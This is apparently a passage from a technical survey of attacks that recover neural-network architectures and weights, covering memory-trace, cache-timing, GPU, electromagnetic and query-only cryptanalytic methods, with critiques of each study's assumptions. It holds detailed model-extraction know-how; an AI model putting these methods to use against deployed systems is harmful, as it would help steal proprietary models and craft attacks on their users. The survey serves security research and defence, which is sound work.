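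The attacker inputs images in which every pixel but one is zero. The convolution's output is then non-zero only where the filter covers that pixel, in a patch the same size as the filter. If the pixel is near the edge of the image, part of the patch falls outside the output, so fewer output values are non-zero. This is called the boundary effect.

Suppose that a filter five pixels wide, with no zero weights, is applied to a single row of pixels and keeps the row at its original length. A bright pixel gives three non-zero outputs in the first position, four in the second, and five in the third or further in. With a filter three pixels wide, it gives two in the first position and three further in. The attacker finds the filter's width by noting how far from the edge the count stops rising. Encryption does not prevent this, because it does not change the number of values that the chip moves.

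*SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) reproduced the effect to design a defence against it. The experiments used filters three, five and seven pixels wide with different shares of zero weights, and 32 input rows, each with the bright pixel in a different place. Zeros in the filter changed the pattern, but it still visibly depended on the filter's width. In a scaled-down LeNet, the effect was strongest in the first layer and weaker in later ones, probably because each layer spreads the single pixel over a larger area. The deeper layers still leaked some information.

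HuffDuff therefore makes possible an attack that compression seemed to prevent, but it mainly recovers filter sizes. The explanation above also leaves out that layers in a real network usually add a constant to each channel, and that the activation function removes some of the non-zero values. The attacker must also be able to choose the inputs freely, for example to send an image with one bright pixel, which someone who can only observe a security camera's chip cannot do.

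### How realistic the traces were

Hua, Zhang and Suh used an accelerator they had designed with built-in monitoring circuits. Custom hardware like this was typical of the field for years. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay (2023) note that most published attacks target either simple embedded devices or custom accelerators on FPGAs, which are chips with user-reconfigurable circuits. In their 2025 survey, Mohammadi and colleagues still use a study of a custom accelerator as their example of leakage through memory. An exception is *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (2019), which uses address traces from an ordinary Nvidia graphics processor.

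Weerasena and Mishra took their main results from a simulator that counts every read without error and can load any amount of data in a single cycle. They also built two of the weight-stationary designs on a small FPGA board and recovered the same four networks, which confirms that the simulator models the designs correctly. But they put the counters into their own circuit, so the experiment does not test whether an outsider could collect such clean counts from someone else's chip. They explain how to adjust the method if loading takes several cycles. They expect the method to work on published chip designs such as MAERI and ShiDianNao, but did not test it on them.

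A small error in the count can greatly change which shapes fit the equations. An output of 43,264 values fits several plausible shapes, but if the attacker counted one value too many, the only square map that fits would be a single pixel with 43,265 channels. A real attacker would have to allow for errors, since memory moves data in blocks and other programs may use it at the same time. Each allowance lets more candidates through, and none of the results above shows how quickly the list of 24 would grow.

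The assumption that the chip finishes one layer before it starts the next is also becoming less safe. *ISOSceles*, by Yang, Emer and Sanchez, describes a chip for sparse networks that overlaps consecutive layers, so that the next layer uses each output while it is still on the chip. This reduces the memory traffic that slowed existing designs. As a side effect, an observer of main memory would no longer see the write and later read that mark the boundary between two such layers, and would have to treat several layers as one.

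The networks are also old. LeNet dates from the 1980s and 1990s, and AlexNet, VGG-16, SqueezeNet and YOLOv2 appeared between 2012 and 2016. None of them uses depthwise convolution, which would need a different equation for the weight count. An attacker facing a newer network would therefore have to consider both layer types at every step. Weerasena and Mishra add that their method does not apply directly to networks with sparse layers, and Mohammadi and colleagues list transformers, the type of network behind current language models, among the open questions in side-channel research.

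## Cache, GPU and electromagnetic measurements on real processors

An outsider usually cannot get a clean list of memory addresses from an ordinary processor. Researchers instead measure short delays, totals of data moved or faint radio emissions, and infer the layers from these. Since 2018 they have tried this on server processors, graphics processors (GPUs), microcontrollers and Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. One attack recovered little more than the order of the layers and their connections, while the attack on the Edge TPU recovered almost every setting.

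### A convolution as a matrix multiplication

Software for ordinary processors often combines the many small multiplications of a convolution into one large matrix multiplication, for which fast libraries exist. In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas worked out how a layer's settings determine the matrix sizes.

The software flattens each filter into a row of one matrix, and each patch of the input that a filter covers into a column of a second matrix. Their product has a row for each filter and a column for each position where the filter fits. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of ten 3 × 3 filters on a padded 5 × 5 colour image.

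| Matrix | Rows | Columns | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | Filter count | Input channels × kernel size² | 10 × 27 |
| Input patches | Input channels × kernel size² | Output height × output width | 27 × 25 |
| Output | Filter count | Output height × output width | 10 × 25 |

An observer who learns the numbers 10, 27 and 25 knows that there are ten filters. Dividing 27 by the three colour channels gives nine, so a square filter must be 3 × 3. The 25 columns mean a 5 × 5 output, but without padding the filter would fit in only nine positions, so the layer must have added a border of zeros. (The paper's formula for the number of columns omits the final + 1 of the output-size formula, apparently by mistake.) The ten filters produce the ten input channels of the next layer, where the observer can repeat the calculation.

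The matrices do not show whether a network shrinks its feature maps by striding or by pooling. If one layer's output has 3,136 columns (a 56 × 56 map) and the next layer's input has 784 (a 28 × 28 map), either a pooling layer halved the map in between or the next convolution has a stride of two. The matrix sizes are the same in both cases. The full tensor shapes would resolve the ambiguity, because a pooling layer has its own input and output.

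### Cache Telepathy's results

Programs on the same cloud processor share its cache, so when the victim's program uses part of it, the time another program takes to fetch data changes slightly. An attacker can tell from these timing changes when the victim ran a particular function, but not which numbers it processed.

For matrix multiplication, this is enough to estimate sizes. Libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache and process them in a fixed order. The OpenBLAS library's block sizes are public, so an attacker can count the repetitions to work out roughly how large each matrix is. The last blocks are usually smaller and take less time, so the attacker can work out the remainder from their timing.

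If a dimension is no more than twice the block size, the attack may give only a range for it. Yan and colleagues narrowed such ranges using the rules of network design. For one layer of ResNet-50, they found that input channels × kernel size² lay between 68 and 384. They had measured 118 filters in the previous layer, which meant 118 input channels in this one. A 1 × 1 filter would give 118, which is within the range, but a 2 × 2 filter would give 472, so the filter had to be 1 × 1. The measured 118 was slightly wrong, and they corrected such errors by rounding to the nearest multiple of 64, in this case 128.

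The attack was tested with two ways of watching the cache, Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe. Flush+Reload needs the attacker and victim to share one copy of the library in memory, which most cloud providers now prevent. Prime+Probe does not need this but gives noisier results. The table shows how many candidate designs remained.

| Library and method | VGG-16, five distinct layers | ResNet-50, four distinct modules |
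|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Over 5.4 trillion | Over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either method | 16 | 512 |
| Intel MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

In the first version of their paper, Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018) gave VGG-16 over 10³⁵ candidate architectures before the attack. That version counted all 16 of the network's layers, many of which repeat, whereas the conference version counts only the five distinct ones. The attack leaves 16 candidates in both versions. The conference version's starting figure is fairer because repeated layers produce similar measurements.

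The number 16 probably comes entirely from the attack's inability to tell striding from pooling. VGG-16's five distinct layers have four size reductions between them, and each could be due to either operation, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If so, the attack had found every filter count and kernel size, and an attacker who knew that VGG networks always shrink their maps by pooling could have picked the right design immediately.

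Intel's MKL library was harder to attack because it handles small matrices differently, in a way Prime+Probe could not track. Most of the 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates come from a single module of ResNet-50, and 41,472 remain without it.

Yan and colleagues estimated that training every candidate would cost about $2,000 for the 16 versions of VGG-16 and $74,000 for the 512 versions of ResNet-50. Training the 6,144 candidates left by MKL would cost over $884,000.

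All these counts assume square filters up to 11 pixels wide and filter counts that are multiples of 64. These assumptions suit VGG-16 and ResNet-50 well, but they would exclude the first layer of AlexNet, which has 96 filters. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 would also hide any unusual filter count a company chose for its own design.

### DeepCache and compiled models

Cache Telepathy works only if the victim uses a library that the attacker has studied in advance. Compiled models don't use such a library, because the compiler generates new code for each layer. Liu, Yuan and colleagues found in *DeepCache* (2024) that this code leaks in another way. Some of them had built BTD, the decompiler for compiled models.

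The leak arises because the compiler splits each layer's channels into groups, sized for that layer, to use the cache well. In one example, it divides 128 input channels into 16 groups of eight and 256 output channels into eight groups of 32. When the program runs, it repeats a short pattern of memory accesses many times. The pattern and the number of repetitions differ between layers, and DeepCache uses machine learning to infer a layer's type and settings from them.

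Liu and colleagues report an accuracy above 80% for many complex cases. Accuracy was similar whether the attacker shared a processor core with the victim or only the larger cache that all the cores use. They try to recover a convolution's filter count, kernel size and stride, but not its padding. The attack does not directly show how the layers connect, but matching output shapes to input shapes cut the possible arrangements from about ten million to fewer than a hundred.

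An accuracy of 80% would leave several mistakes in a deep network. BTD is much more accurate, but it needs a copy of the compiled program. DeepCache needs only to run on the same processor, send inputs to the model, and have access to the compiler that produced it. Most makers of deep-learning compilers publish their code.

### Predicting the order of layers on a GPU

A GPU may not run a convolution as a single matrix multiplication. Nvidia's software library has seven methods for convolution and chooses among them while the network runs. It also turns each layer into one or more small GPU programs (also called kernels, but unrelated to kernel size). According to *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2019), one convolution can become more than ten such programs, and a typical network 65 to 1,500. An observer of these programs cannot easily tell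 where one layer ends and the next begins.

*DeepSniffer*, the conference version of this work by Hu, Liang and colleagues, first predicts the order of the layers and leaves their dimensions to a later step. For each GPU program, it uses the running time, the amounts of data read and written, and the ratio of input to output. If the attacker can also see memory addresses, it also uses how far back in the sequence the program's input was produced.

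Many layers look alike by these measures. A version of DeepSniffer that judged each GPU program separately was wrong about 30% of the time, and more than half the time on deep networks. DeepSniffer therefore uses the surrounding layers to identify each layer, much as speech-recognition software uses the surrounding words to identify a sound. For example, an activation function often follows a convolution, but a fully connected layer rarely follows one directly. The team trained the predictor on randomly generated networks, so it did not need to have seen the victim's design.

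DeepSniffer's error rate is the number of layers someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the predicted list, divided by the number of layers in the true list. Without using addresses, the error rate was 1.7% for VGG19 and 2.0% for AlexNet. With addresses, it was 4.0% for ResNet34, 6.8% for ResNet152 and 14.4% for NASNet, a complicated network designed by a search algorithm. In ResNet18, DeepSniffer missed one normalisation layer and added activation functions that were not there, but these mistakes do little harm because neither kind of layer changes the shape of the data.

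Hu and colleagues tested the effect of noise by randomly altering the measurements. As the alterations grew from 5% to 30%, the average error rate rose from 8% to 16%. They conclude that the predictor is not sensitive to noise, but that seems too strong given that the error rate doubled. They also altered only the measured values, whereas a real recording might miss some GPU programs entirely or include others from a different task.

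DeepSniffer finds the connections from memory addresses, much as the attacks on accelerators do, but it needs only part of the address trace.

DeepSniffer recovers the dimensions last, and only approximately. An activation function on a GPU fetches nearly all its input from main memory, so the amount of data it reads is close to the feature map's element count. DeepSniffer then searches for layer settings that fit these counts, as in the work on accelerators. It assumes square feature maps and a stride of one, tries the usual kernel sizes and picks one of the solutions at random.

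ResNet18's first layer shows how this can go wrong. The attack estimated its output at 803,008 values, only 0.02% above the true 802,816 (112 × 112 with 64 channels). But a 224 × 224 map with 16 channels also has 802,816 values, and it fits a stride of one on the 224 × 224 input image. The true layer has a stride of two, which the assumption rules out.

Hu and colleagues did not aim to recover exact dimensions, because the order and connections of the layers were enough to fool the victim model. They built four copies of ResNet18 with the recovered layer order and different, incorrect dimensions, trained them, and used them to design altered images. These images made the real ResNet18 give a chosen wrong answer 75.9% of the time. Images designed on other members of the ResNet family succeeded 43% of the time, and images designed on unrelated networks at most 25.5%. The copies would be much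 less useful for recovering the victim's weights.

### From microcontrollers to accelerators

Electric currents in a chip produce weak radio waves that a probe held close to the chip can pick up. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) recorded these waves from two microcontrollers, the simple processors found in sensors and wearable devices.

These chips carry out one multiplication at a time, so a recording shows a series of similar shapes for the multiplications, followed by a different shape for the activation function. In small networks, the team could count the units in a fully connected layer by eye. They identified the activation function by how long it took. To recover a weight, they used known inputs to predict what the chip should produce for each possible value, then chose the value whose prediction best matched the recordings.

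A copy of a four-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, with 200 units per layer, was 98.15% accurate, against 98.16% for the original. A copy of a seven-layer convolutional network that classifies small photographs was 78.11% accurate, against the original's 78.47%.

The second result is impressive as a recovery of weights, but it gives little information about layer hyperparameters. Batina and colleagues describe recovering the convolutions' weights and the type of pooling, but they do not report finding the kernel size, stride or padding from the recordings.

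Measurements from an accelerator are harder to interpret because it performs thousands of multiplications at once. Gupta and colleagues (2023) attacked NVDLA, an accelerator design that Nvidia has made public. They trained neural networks to recognise layers from power and timing measurements, and reported recovering the number of layers, their types and their kernel sizes, even while Linux ran other tasks in the background. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) criticise the study for covering only shallow networks, not recovering pooling types or activation functions, and requiring many trained recognition models.

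### The attack on Google's Edge TPU

Kurian and colleagues tried a different approach on the Edge TPU, a commercial chip whose inner workings Google has not published. They argue that a recogniser trained in advance cannot work for arbitrary networks, because a layer's radio signal depends on the layers before it. In one of their examples, two networks have identical pooling layers, but the preceding convolution has eight filters in one and 32 in the other. The pooling layer in the 32-filter network has four times as much data to process, and its signal looks very different.

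Their list of possible settings for a single layer has 5,528 entries, so two consecutive layers have about 30 million combinations. A recogniser would need examples of all of them.

TPUXtract avoids this by recovering one layer at a time. It runs every entry on the list as the first layer, on a chip the attacker controls, and keeps the one whose signal best matches the victim's. It then tests every entry as the second layer, and so on. Each new layer adds 5,528 tests instead of multiplying the total by 5,528.

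This is also how the method handles unknown networks. It compares the victim with examples made during the attack, not with published designs, so a company's private design should be no harder to recover than a famous one, though each layer's settings must still be on the list.

The team tested the attack on 18 public models for classifying images, finding objects, labelling pixels and estimating people's poses. The models included MobileNet, Inception and ResNet-50, and the largest had 242 layers. For each convolution, the attack tried to recover the filter count, kernel size, stride, padding type and activation function. Average accuracy was 99.91%, and 14 of the 18 models were recovered without error. In MobileNet V2, the attack got one of 308 settings wrong, reporting 963 units for a fully connected layer that had 965.

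The published list does not quite fit these results. It includes kernel sizes from two to seven and filter counts that are powers of two, but most convolutions in ResNet-50 have 1 × 1 filters, and MobileNet V2 normally has layers with 24 or 96 filters. Kurian and colleagues write that an attacker can extend the list, so they may have used a longer one in the tests, but they don't explain the mismatch.

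Dilation is not on the list either. One of the models with a perfect score was a version of DeepLab v3, a pixel-labelling network whose design relies on dilation, so "all settings correct" cannot have included dilation. The tests also did not cover transposed convolutions as such, because the Edge TPU does not support them and seems to run them as ordinary convolutions.

The accuracy figure leaves out most of the work of finding connections between layers, because in the main tests the researchers assumed that the attacker would guess them correctly. Seventeen of the 18 models have layers that add or join the outputs of two earlier layers. The attack can recognise such a layer and one of its inputs, but not the other. For additions, the researchers found the second input by setting the weights of earlier layers to zero and watching for a weaker signal. An attacker would have to interfere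 with the victim model to do this, and the researchers do not explain how. The method does not work for joined outputs. In the examples shown, a wrong guess about the connections did not affect the next layer's settings.

Recovering one layer takes about three hours. At that rate, the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days, and the 242-layer model about a month. Kurian and colleagues suggest testing the most likely settings first to save time.

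### How the studies compare

The table covers the settings of convolution layers unless it says otherwise.

| Study | Access needed | Recovered | Missed | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues (Cache Telepathy) | A program on the victim's processor, and a known matrix library | Filter count, kernel size, padding | Whether a reduction in size is a stride or pooling | VGG-16, ResNet-50 |
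| Liu and colleagues (DeepCache) | A program on the victim's processor, and a known compiler | Filter count, kernel size, stride | Padding, connections | Models from two compilers |
| Hu and colleagues (DeepSniffer) | GPU memory traffic and program timings | Layer order, connections, approximate element counts | Exact filter count, kernel size, stride and padding | AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and NASNet models |
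| Batina and colleagues (CSI NN) | A probe close to the chip, and known inputs | Weights, pooling type | Kernel size, stride, padding | One convolutional network, several fully connected ones |
| Gupta and colleagues (NVDLA) | Power and timing measurements | Layer types, kernel size | Pooling type, activation function | Shallow networks |
| Kurian and colleagues (TPUXtract) | A probe close to the chip, chosen inputs, and the ability to run other models on it | Filter count, kernel size, stride, padding, activation function | Dilation, some connections, weights | 18 public models |

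The most complete results, from Cache Telepathy and TPUXtract, depend partly on better measurements and partly on a limited list of settings that the researchers considered reasonable. DeepSniffer might also have produced exact-looking answers with stricter assumptions. The cache attacks need less access than attacks that use a probe, which matters more to a cloud company than a few percentage points of accuracy.

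### From the laboratory to the field

These teams ran the victim networks on their own equipment and did not attack any product in use. They mostly chose networks that anyone can download.

Some studies also made the attacker's task easier than it would be in practice. Hu and colleagues used Nvidia's performance-measuring tool to get the figures that tapping a GPU's wires should provide. The experiment shows that those figures are enough to identify the layers, but it does not test whether an attacker could collect them. Yan and colleagues ran the attacker and the victim as two programs on one workstation, and the victim used a single processor core. In a cloud, the attacker would first have to get onto the same chip as the victim, which the team considers feasible based on earlier research. Other customers' programs would also be using the cache.

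The electromagnetic measurements required opening the device. Batina and colleagues removed the chips' packaging, although they expect better antennas to make this unnecessary. Kurian and colleagues removed a fan and heat sink. Opening the device is no obstacle for someone who has bought it, but it would be for the hospital employee in Horváth and colleagues' example, who has to leave the ultrasound machine in working order.

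The attacker in TPUXtract can load other models onto the board that runs the victim model. Someone with that much control could often copy the model file, so the attack matters mainly when the developer has encrypted the file or restricted access to it. An attacker might then buy a second board to run the comparisons on. The researchers used the same set-up for the victim and the comparisons, so their results do not show how much accuracy would drop with a second board.

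There is still a good argument for taking the physical attacks seriously. A manufacturer may sell thousands of devices with the same network inside, and the attacker needs to succeed on only one of them. Hu and colleagues make this point about networks in cars and other equipment. An attacker who buys one of these devices can spend a month measuring it, repeat the measurements that fail and damage the hardware if necessary.

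Adapting an attack to a different chip takes additional work. DeepSniffer's predictor was trained on one combination of GPU and software, and would need new training examples for another. TPUXtract needs no such training, but Kurian and colleagues acknowledge that some of its fixed thresholds may have to change. In a 2024 study of Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small GPU computer, Horváth, Chmielewski and others avoided part of the difficulty by assuming that the target was one of a set of known networks.

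DeepTheft, an attack that Liu and colleagues discuss, predicts a network's architecture with high accuracy from the energy readings that Intel and AMD processors provide to software. The attacker therefore needs neither a probe nor physical access to the processor. A cloud company can stop the attack by switching off access to the readings.

Closing the other leaks would add more overhead. Yan and colleagues recommend giving each program its own part of the cache, which would slow programs moderately. Kurian and colleagues, who reported their findings to Google, suggest adding dummy operations at random points or changing the order in which the layers run. They did not test either idea on the Edge TPU.

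## Recovering convolution settings from queries alone

A customer of an image-recognition service can choose which images to send and read the answers, but cannot see any tensor inside the network. An attacker using HuffDuff also sends chosen images, but must watch the chip's memory traffic as well, and NeuroScope needs the data that each operator receives and produces. An attacker with queries alone can guess a network's settings by comparing its answers with those of known networks, or deduce them from how its output changes with the input. Researchers showed in 2017 that guessing works fairly well. The first exact deduction of a convolutional network's settings came in September 2026.

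### Guessing from the answers of known networks

Two networks that read handwritten digits equally well still differ in their confidence and in which wrong digits they rate as likely. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to infer a network's design from such differences. They first trained 10,000 small digit-reading networks, which took 40 days on a graphics processor, and discarded those that scored below 98%. They then combined some of the remaining networks into groups that give a joint answer, which brought the collection to 11,282. They trained the classifier on 5,000 of these and tested it on 1,000 others.

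The basic version sends the same 100 images to every network. For each image, the network returns ten probabilities, one per digit, so the classifier receives 1,000 numbers per network. From these it predicts 12 attributes, including the numbers of convolution and fully connected layers, the activation function, the use of max pooling, the approximate number of weights and several details of the training. Of a convolution layer's own hyperparameters, it predicts only kernel size, not filter count, stride or padding. Kernel size was either 3 or 5, and the same in every layer of a network.

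The table shows how the results depended on the images and on how much of the answer the service returned.

| Images sent | Answer returned | Kernel size correct | Average over 12 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | None | 50.0% | 34.9% |
| 100 ordinary digits | Ten probabilities | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| 100 ordinary digits | All digits, ranked by likelihood | 80.0% | 69.7% |
| 100 ordinary digits | Least likely digit | 64.0% | 54.4% |
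| 100 ordinary digits | Most likely digit | 49.9% | 39.5% |
| One specially designed image per attribute | Most likely digit | 88.5% | 52.7% |
| 100 specially designed images | Ten probabilities | 97.7% | 80.1% |

With ordinary images, the digit ranked most likely revealed nothing about the kernel size, because all the networks classified nearly every image correctly and their top predictions hardly differed. The digits ranked least likely varied more and were therefore more informative.

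An attacker can get around this by designing an image that reveals the kernel size. Oh and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels until their training networks tended to return one digit if they had one kernel size and a different digit if they had the other. They then sent the image to an unknown network in a single query and inferred its kernel size from the digit it returned, which gave the right answer 88.5% of the time. The method was also good at detecting max pooling (94.8%) but much worse at most other attributes, possibly because kernel size and pooling both concern how a network combines neighbouring pixels.

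### When the victim differs from the training networks

For these results, the team drew the training and test networks at random from the same collection, which favours the attacker. Oh and colleagues also trained the classifier on one kind of network and tested it on another. With designed images, a classifier trained only on networks with two or three convolution layers kept 92% of its advantage over random guessing when the victim had four. It kept 81% when the victim also had more fully connected layers than any training network. It did worst when the victim had been trained with a different algorithm and batch size (the number of images processed at once), keeping 70%.

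These figures understate the problem because they leave out the attributes on which the victim differed. The team also never tested an unfamiliar kernel size. A classifier trained only on kernel sizes 3 and 5 must choose one of them, even if the victim's filters are 7 × 7.

The team tried a simpler task on 19 public photograph-classification networks from five families, such as ResNet and VGG. With 100 queries, their classifier identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Knowing the family helped an attacker slightly, since altered images designed on networks of the predicted family fooled the victim 85.7% of the time, compared with 82.2% for images designed on a mixture of families. But the family name does not reveal any particular layer's settings, and the method can't identify a design outside the five families.

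### Clues in altered images and published plots

An image altered to fool a network carries traces of that network's design. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) made such images for 135 networks with kernel sizes of 3, 5 or 7, three activation functions and three proportions of zero weights. They trained a small network to predict these settings from the images. This requires no queries to the victim network, but someone must already have used that network to make the images. The method may therefore be more useful to an investigator who has found such images and wants to know which network they were made to fool.

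Accuracy depended strongly on how the images were altered. When a simple method that uses the victim's gradients altered them, 97% of predictions were correct if the researchers supplied the exact change to each pixel, and 79% if they supplied only the altered image. For a method that tries random changes, only 44% were correct even with the exact changes, compared with 33% expected from guessing. These figures are averages over kernel size, activation function and zero weights for one architecture, ResNet9. Accuracy fell sharply when the images came from an architecture that was not in the training data.

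Plots in research papers also give clues. A t-SNE plot is a scatter diagram that places images close together if a network represents them in similar ways. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on such plots from networks they had built. It chose correctly between kernel sizes of 3 and 5 in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It identified the activation function correctly from three options in 92.4% of cases.

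Given a plot, the same approach correctly identified which of six well-known designs had produced it 77.1% of the time, or 92.8% if the attacker already knew the training settings. However, a classifier trained on networks for one set of photographs and tested on networks for another was right only 22.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Someone with only a plot would learn little about the network's convolution layers.

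### Finding a filter's outline in the output

The exact approach comes from cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, and treats the network as a formula with unknown numbers. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), applies this approach to ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

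Suppose a filter's sum for one patch of the image is slightly below zero. ReLU turns it into zero, so making a pixel in the patch a little brighter doesn't change the value the layer passes on. If the attacker keeps brightening the pixel and the sum rises above zero, that value begins to grow, and the network's output starts to change at a different rate. The input at which this happens is called a critical point. By comparing the outputs for inputs very close to a critical point, the attacker can calculate how strongly each pixel affects the filter's sum.

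The result is a vector with one number for each pixel. For a 3 × 3 filter on a 5 × 5 image, the vector has 25 numbers. Nine of them are the filter's weights, all multiplied by the same unknown factor, and they form a 3 × 3 block. The other 16 are zero because the filter does not touch those pixels in that position. The attacker recognises a convolution by these zeros, since every input to a fully connected layer affects every output and all 25 numbers would normally be nonzero.

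The blocks reveal the settings as follows:

- The width of a complete block is the kernel size.
- Other critical points give blocks in other positions. If the blocks start in columns 1, 3 and 5, the filter moves two pixels at a time, so the stride is two.
- If the layer adds a border of zeros, some positions of the filter hang over the edge of the image. The weights on the border do not appear in the vector, so a 3 × 3 block may be cut down to 3 × 2. Without padding, every block is complete.
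- A filter uses the same weights in every position, so its blocks all contain the same numbers apart from the common factor. The attacker sorts the blocks into groups with matching numbers, and each group is one filter.

The same search also finds critical points from deeper layers. Their vectors usually cover a larger area of several overlapping blocks, and the numbers rarely repeat from one vector to the next. The method therefore keeps blocks that are completely filled and whose numbers recur. After recovering the first layer's settings and weights, the attacker can calculate that layer's output for any image and repeat the method on the second layer.

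Some of these conclusions are reliable only if the attacker finds many critical points. An attacker who found only every second position of a filter would think the stride was twice its true value. The method infers that a layer has no padding when it finds no cut-off blocks, which is convincing only if it has found enough blocks near the border. A filter that produced no critical points would be missing from the filter count.

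### Pooling windows

The vectors also reveal a pooling layer's type and window size, which tensor shapes often leave open.

Max pooling creates a second kind of critical point. When two values in a pooling window are tied for the largest, a tiny change to the image decides which one the layer passes on. The vector for such a point is the difference between two copies of the filter in different positions, so its nonzero numbers form two blocks, which often overlap. Finding these points shows that the layer uses max pooling. The greatest distance between the two blocks gives the window size. For example, with a convolution stride of one, a greatest distance of two pixels means the window is three values wide. The spacing between windows gives the pooling stride.

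Average pooling does not create any points of this kind, but its effect shows in the next layer, because every value in a pooling window has the same influence on the average. When Liu and colleagues trace the next layer's vector back through the pooling step, a 2 × 2 window appears as squares of four equal numbers. Without pooling, the numbers do not repeat in this way.

### The September 2026 tests

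The team first tested the method on networks from earlier studies, including a variant of LeNet-5. All had two convolution layers with 5 × 5 filters, a stride of one, no padding and 2 × 2 max pooling. They differed in their filter counts. The method recovered every architecture exactly, whether the network returned its raw output scores or only a label. When the network returns only a label, the attacker looks for critical points at which two labels are also tied, and these points lead to the same vectors.

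For one network that returned scores, recovering the architecture and weights took about 1.46 million queries (2^20.48) and 159 seconds. Recovering the architecture took about 214,000 of those queries (2^17.71) and 17 of those seconds. An attacker who wants the weights has to send those 214,000 queries anyway, so finding the architecture adds little more than the time needed to analyse the vectors.

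These networks were too similar to show that the method can distinguish different settings, so the team built a network with three dissimilar convolution layers and trained it to read digits in MNIST images enlarged to 32 × 32 pixels. They collected 700 critical points for each layer and recovered all the settings in the table.

| Setting | Evidence in the vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
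| Kernel size | Width of a complete block | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Stride | Smallest distance between blocks | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Padding | Cut-off blocks at the border | Same | Same | Valid |
| Filter count | Groups of blocks with matching numbers | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pooling | Pairs of blocks, or squares of equal numbers | None | Average, 2 × 2 | Max, 3 × 3 with a stride of 2 |

This is a better test of the method, although it covers only one network and only raw scores. The researchers have not shown that it can recover such varied settings from labels alone.

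### How far the results extend

The three convolution layers in the varied network have only 113 weights in total, excluding biases. The version of AlexNet in the memory-trace studies has 614,400 in its second layer alone. The varied network classified 89.3% of the test digits correctly, so Oh and colleagues, who required 98%, would have discarded it.

Liu and colleagues argue that the number of critical points needed does not depend on the number of weights in a filter. This is reasonable, since a few clear blocks are enough to measure the width of a block. But a vector for the first layer has one unknown per input value, and a 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, compared with 1,024 in the enlarged digits, so each vector would probably take many more queries. The experiments do not show whether the method would remain practical on a network of ordinary size.

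The method assumes square filters and a simple chain of convolution layers followed by fully connected ones. The tests included no depthwise or transposed layers and no ResNet-style shortcuts. The method omits dilation from its list of settings and looks for blocks without gaps, whereas a dilated filter would leave gaps between its weights.

Padding is also harder to recover in practice than in these tests, because the method can return only "same" or "valid". With a 3 × 3 filter, a stride of two and an image of even size, Keras's "same" option pads only two sides, whereas ResNet models in PyTorch usually pad all four. The method would return "same" in both cases, so a copy could be shifted by one pixel. In the tests, all the layers with "same" padding had a stride of one, for which the two conventions agree.

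The attacker must also be able to send any numbers as input, and the network must calculate with 64-bit precision. Ordinary image files store brightness as whole numbers, which may not allow the tiny changes the method needs. Many models that run on phones use 8-bit integers and ReLU6, which the tests do not cover.

### Attacks that start from a known architecture

Earlier in 2026, several teams published ways to recover a convolutional network's weights from queries. According to Liu, Ma and colleagues, all existing attacks of this kind assumed the attacker already knew the architecture.

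In *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) used output scores to recover weights from a compact VGG-type network they had trained to classify small colour photographs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sun, Lei and colleagues (2026) needed only labels to recover the weights of LeNet-5. Their method handles average pooling, and its largest relative error was about one part in 220,000. In *End-to-End Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) also used labels.

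The architecture attack builds on two other papers from the same year. For networks that return scores, it takes its search for critical points from *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling*, by Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026). For networks that return only labels, it uses the same team's *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026). Both attacks calculate the vectors as a first step towards recovering the weights. Liu, Ma and colleagues noticed that the architecture could also be worked out from the vectors, and inserted their analysis before the remaining steps.

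The physical attacks on weights in Horváth and colleagues' survey required the attacker to know the architecture first. With this method, the attacker starts recovering the weights without knowing the layer settings and learns those settings from the first results. Keeping the architecture secret therefore does not hinder this kind of weight recovery, at least on networks small enough for it to work.

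### Fully connected networks

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for networks without convolutions, where the unknown settings are the number of layers and the number of units in each. The team guesses the number of units in a layer, starting from one, and looks for signs that the guess is wrong. If it is too high, the vectors for the next layer end in one zero for each unit that does not exist, so a guess of 23 for a layer with 20 units would give three zeros. The team's other method is to check whether certain pairs of inputs give equal outputs, which happens only when the guess is right.

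The team recovered the architecture of every network they tested, using raw output scores. For a network that read handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 64 units each, this took 8 to 14 million queries and 44 minutes to two and a half hours, depending on the route. For three of the networks, the researchers made one route easier by supplying the signs of the weights (whether each set was positive or negative) instead of recovering them.

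The two results complement each other, since most image classifiers of this type end with fully connected layers, which Liu, Ma and colleagues leave to existing methods. Yi Chen co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent evidence that the general approach works.

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes NightVision, a related method for language models that companies offer through an interface. It uses queries to infer a model's number of layers, number of parameters and hidden dimension (the length of the vectors that its layers pass on).

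### Returning less information

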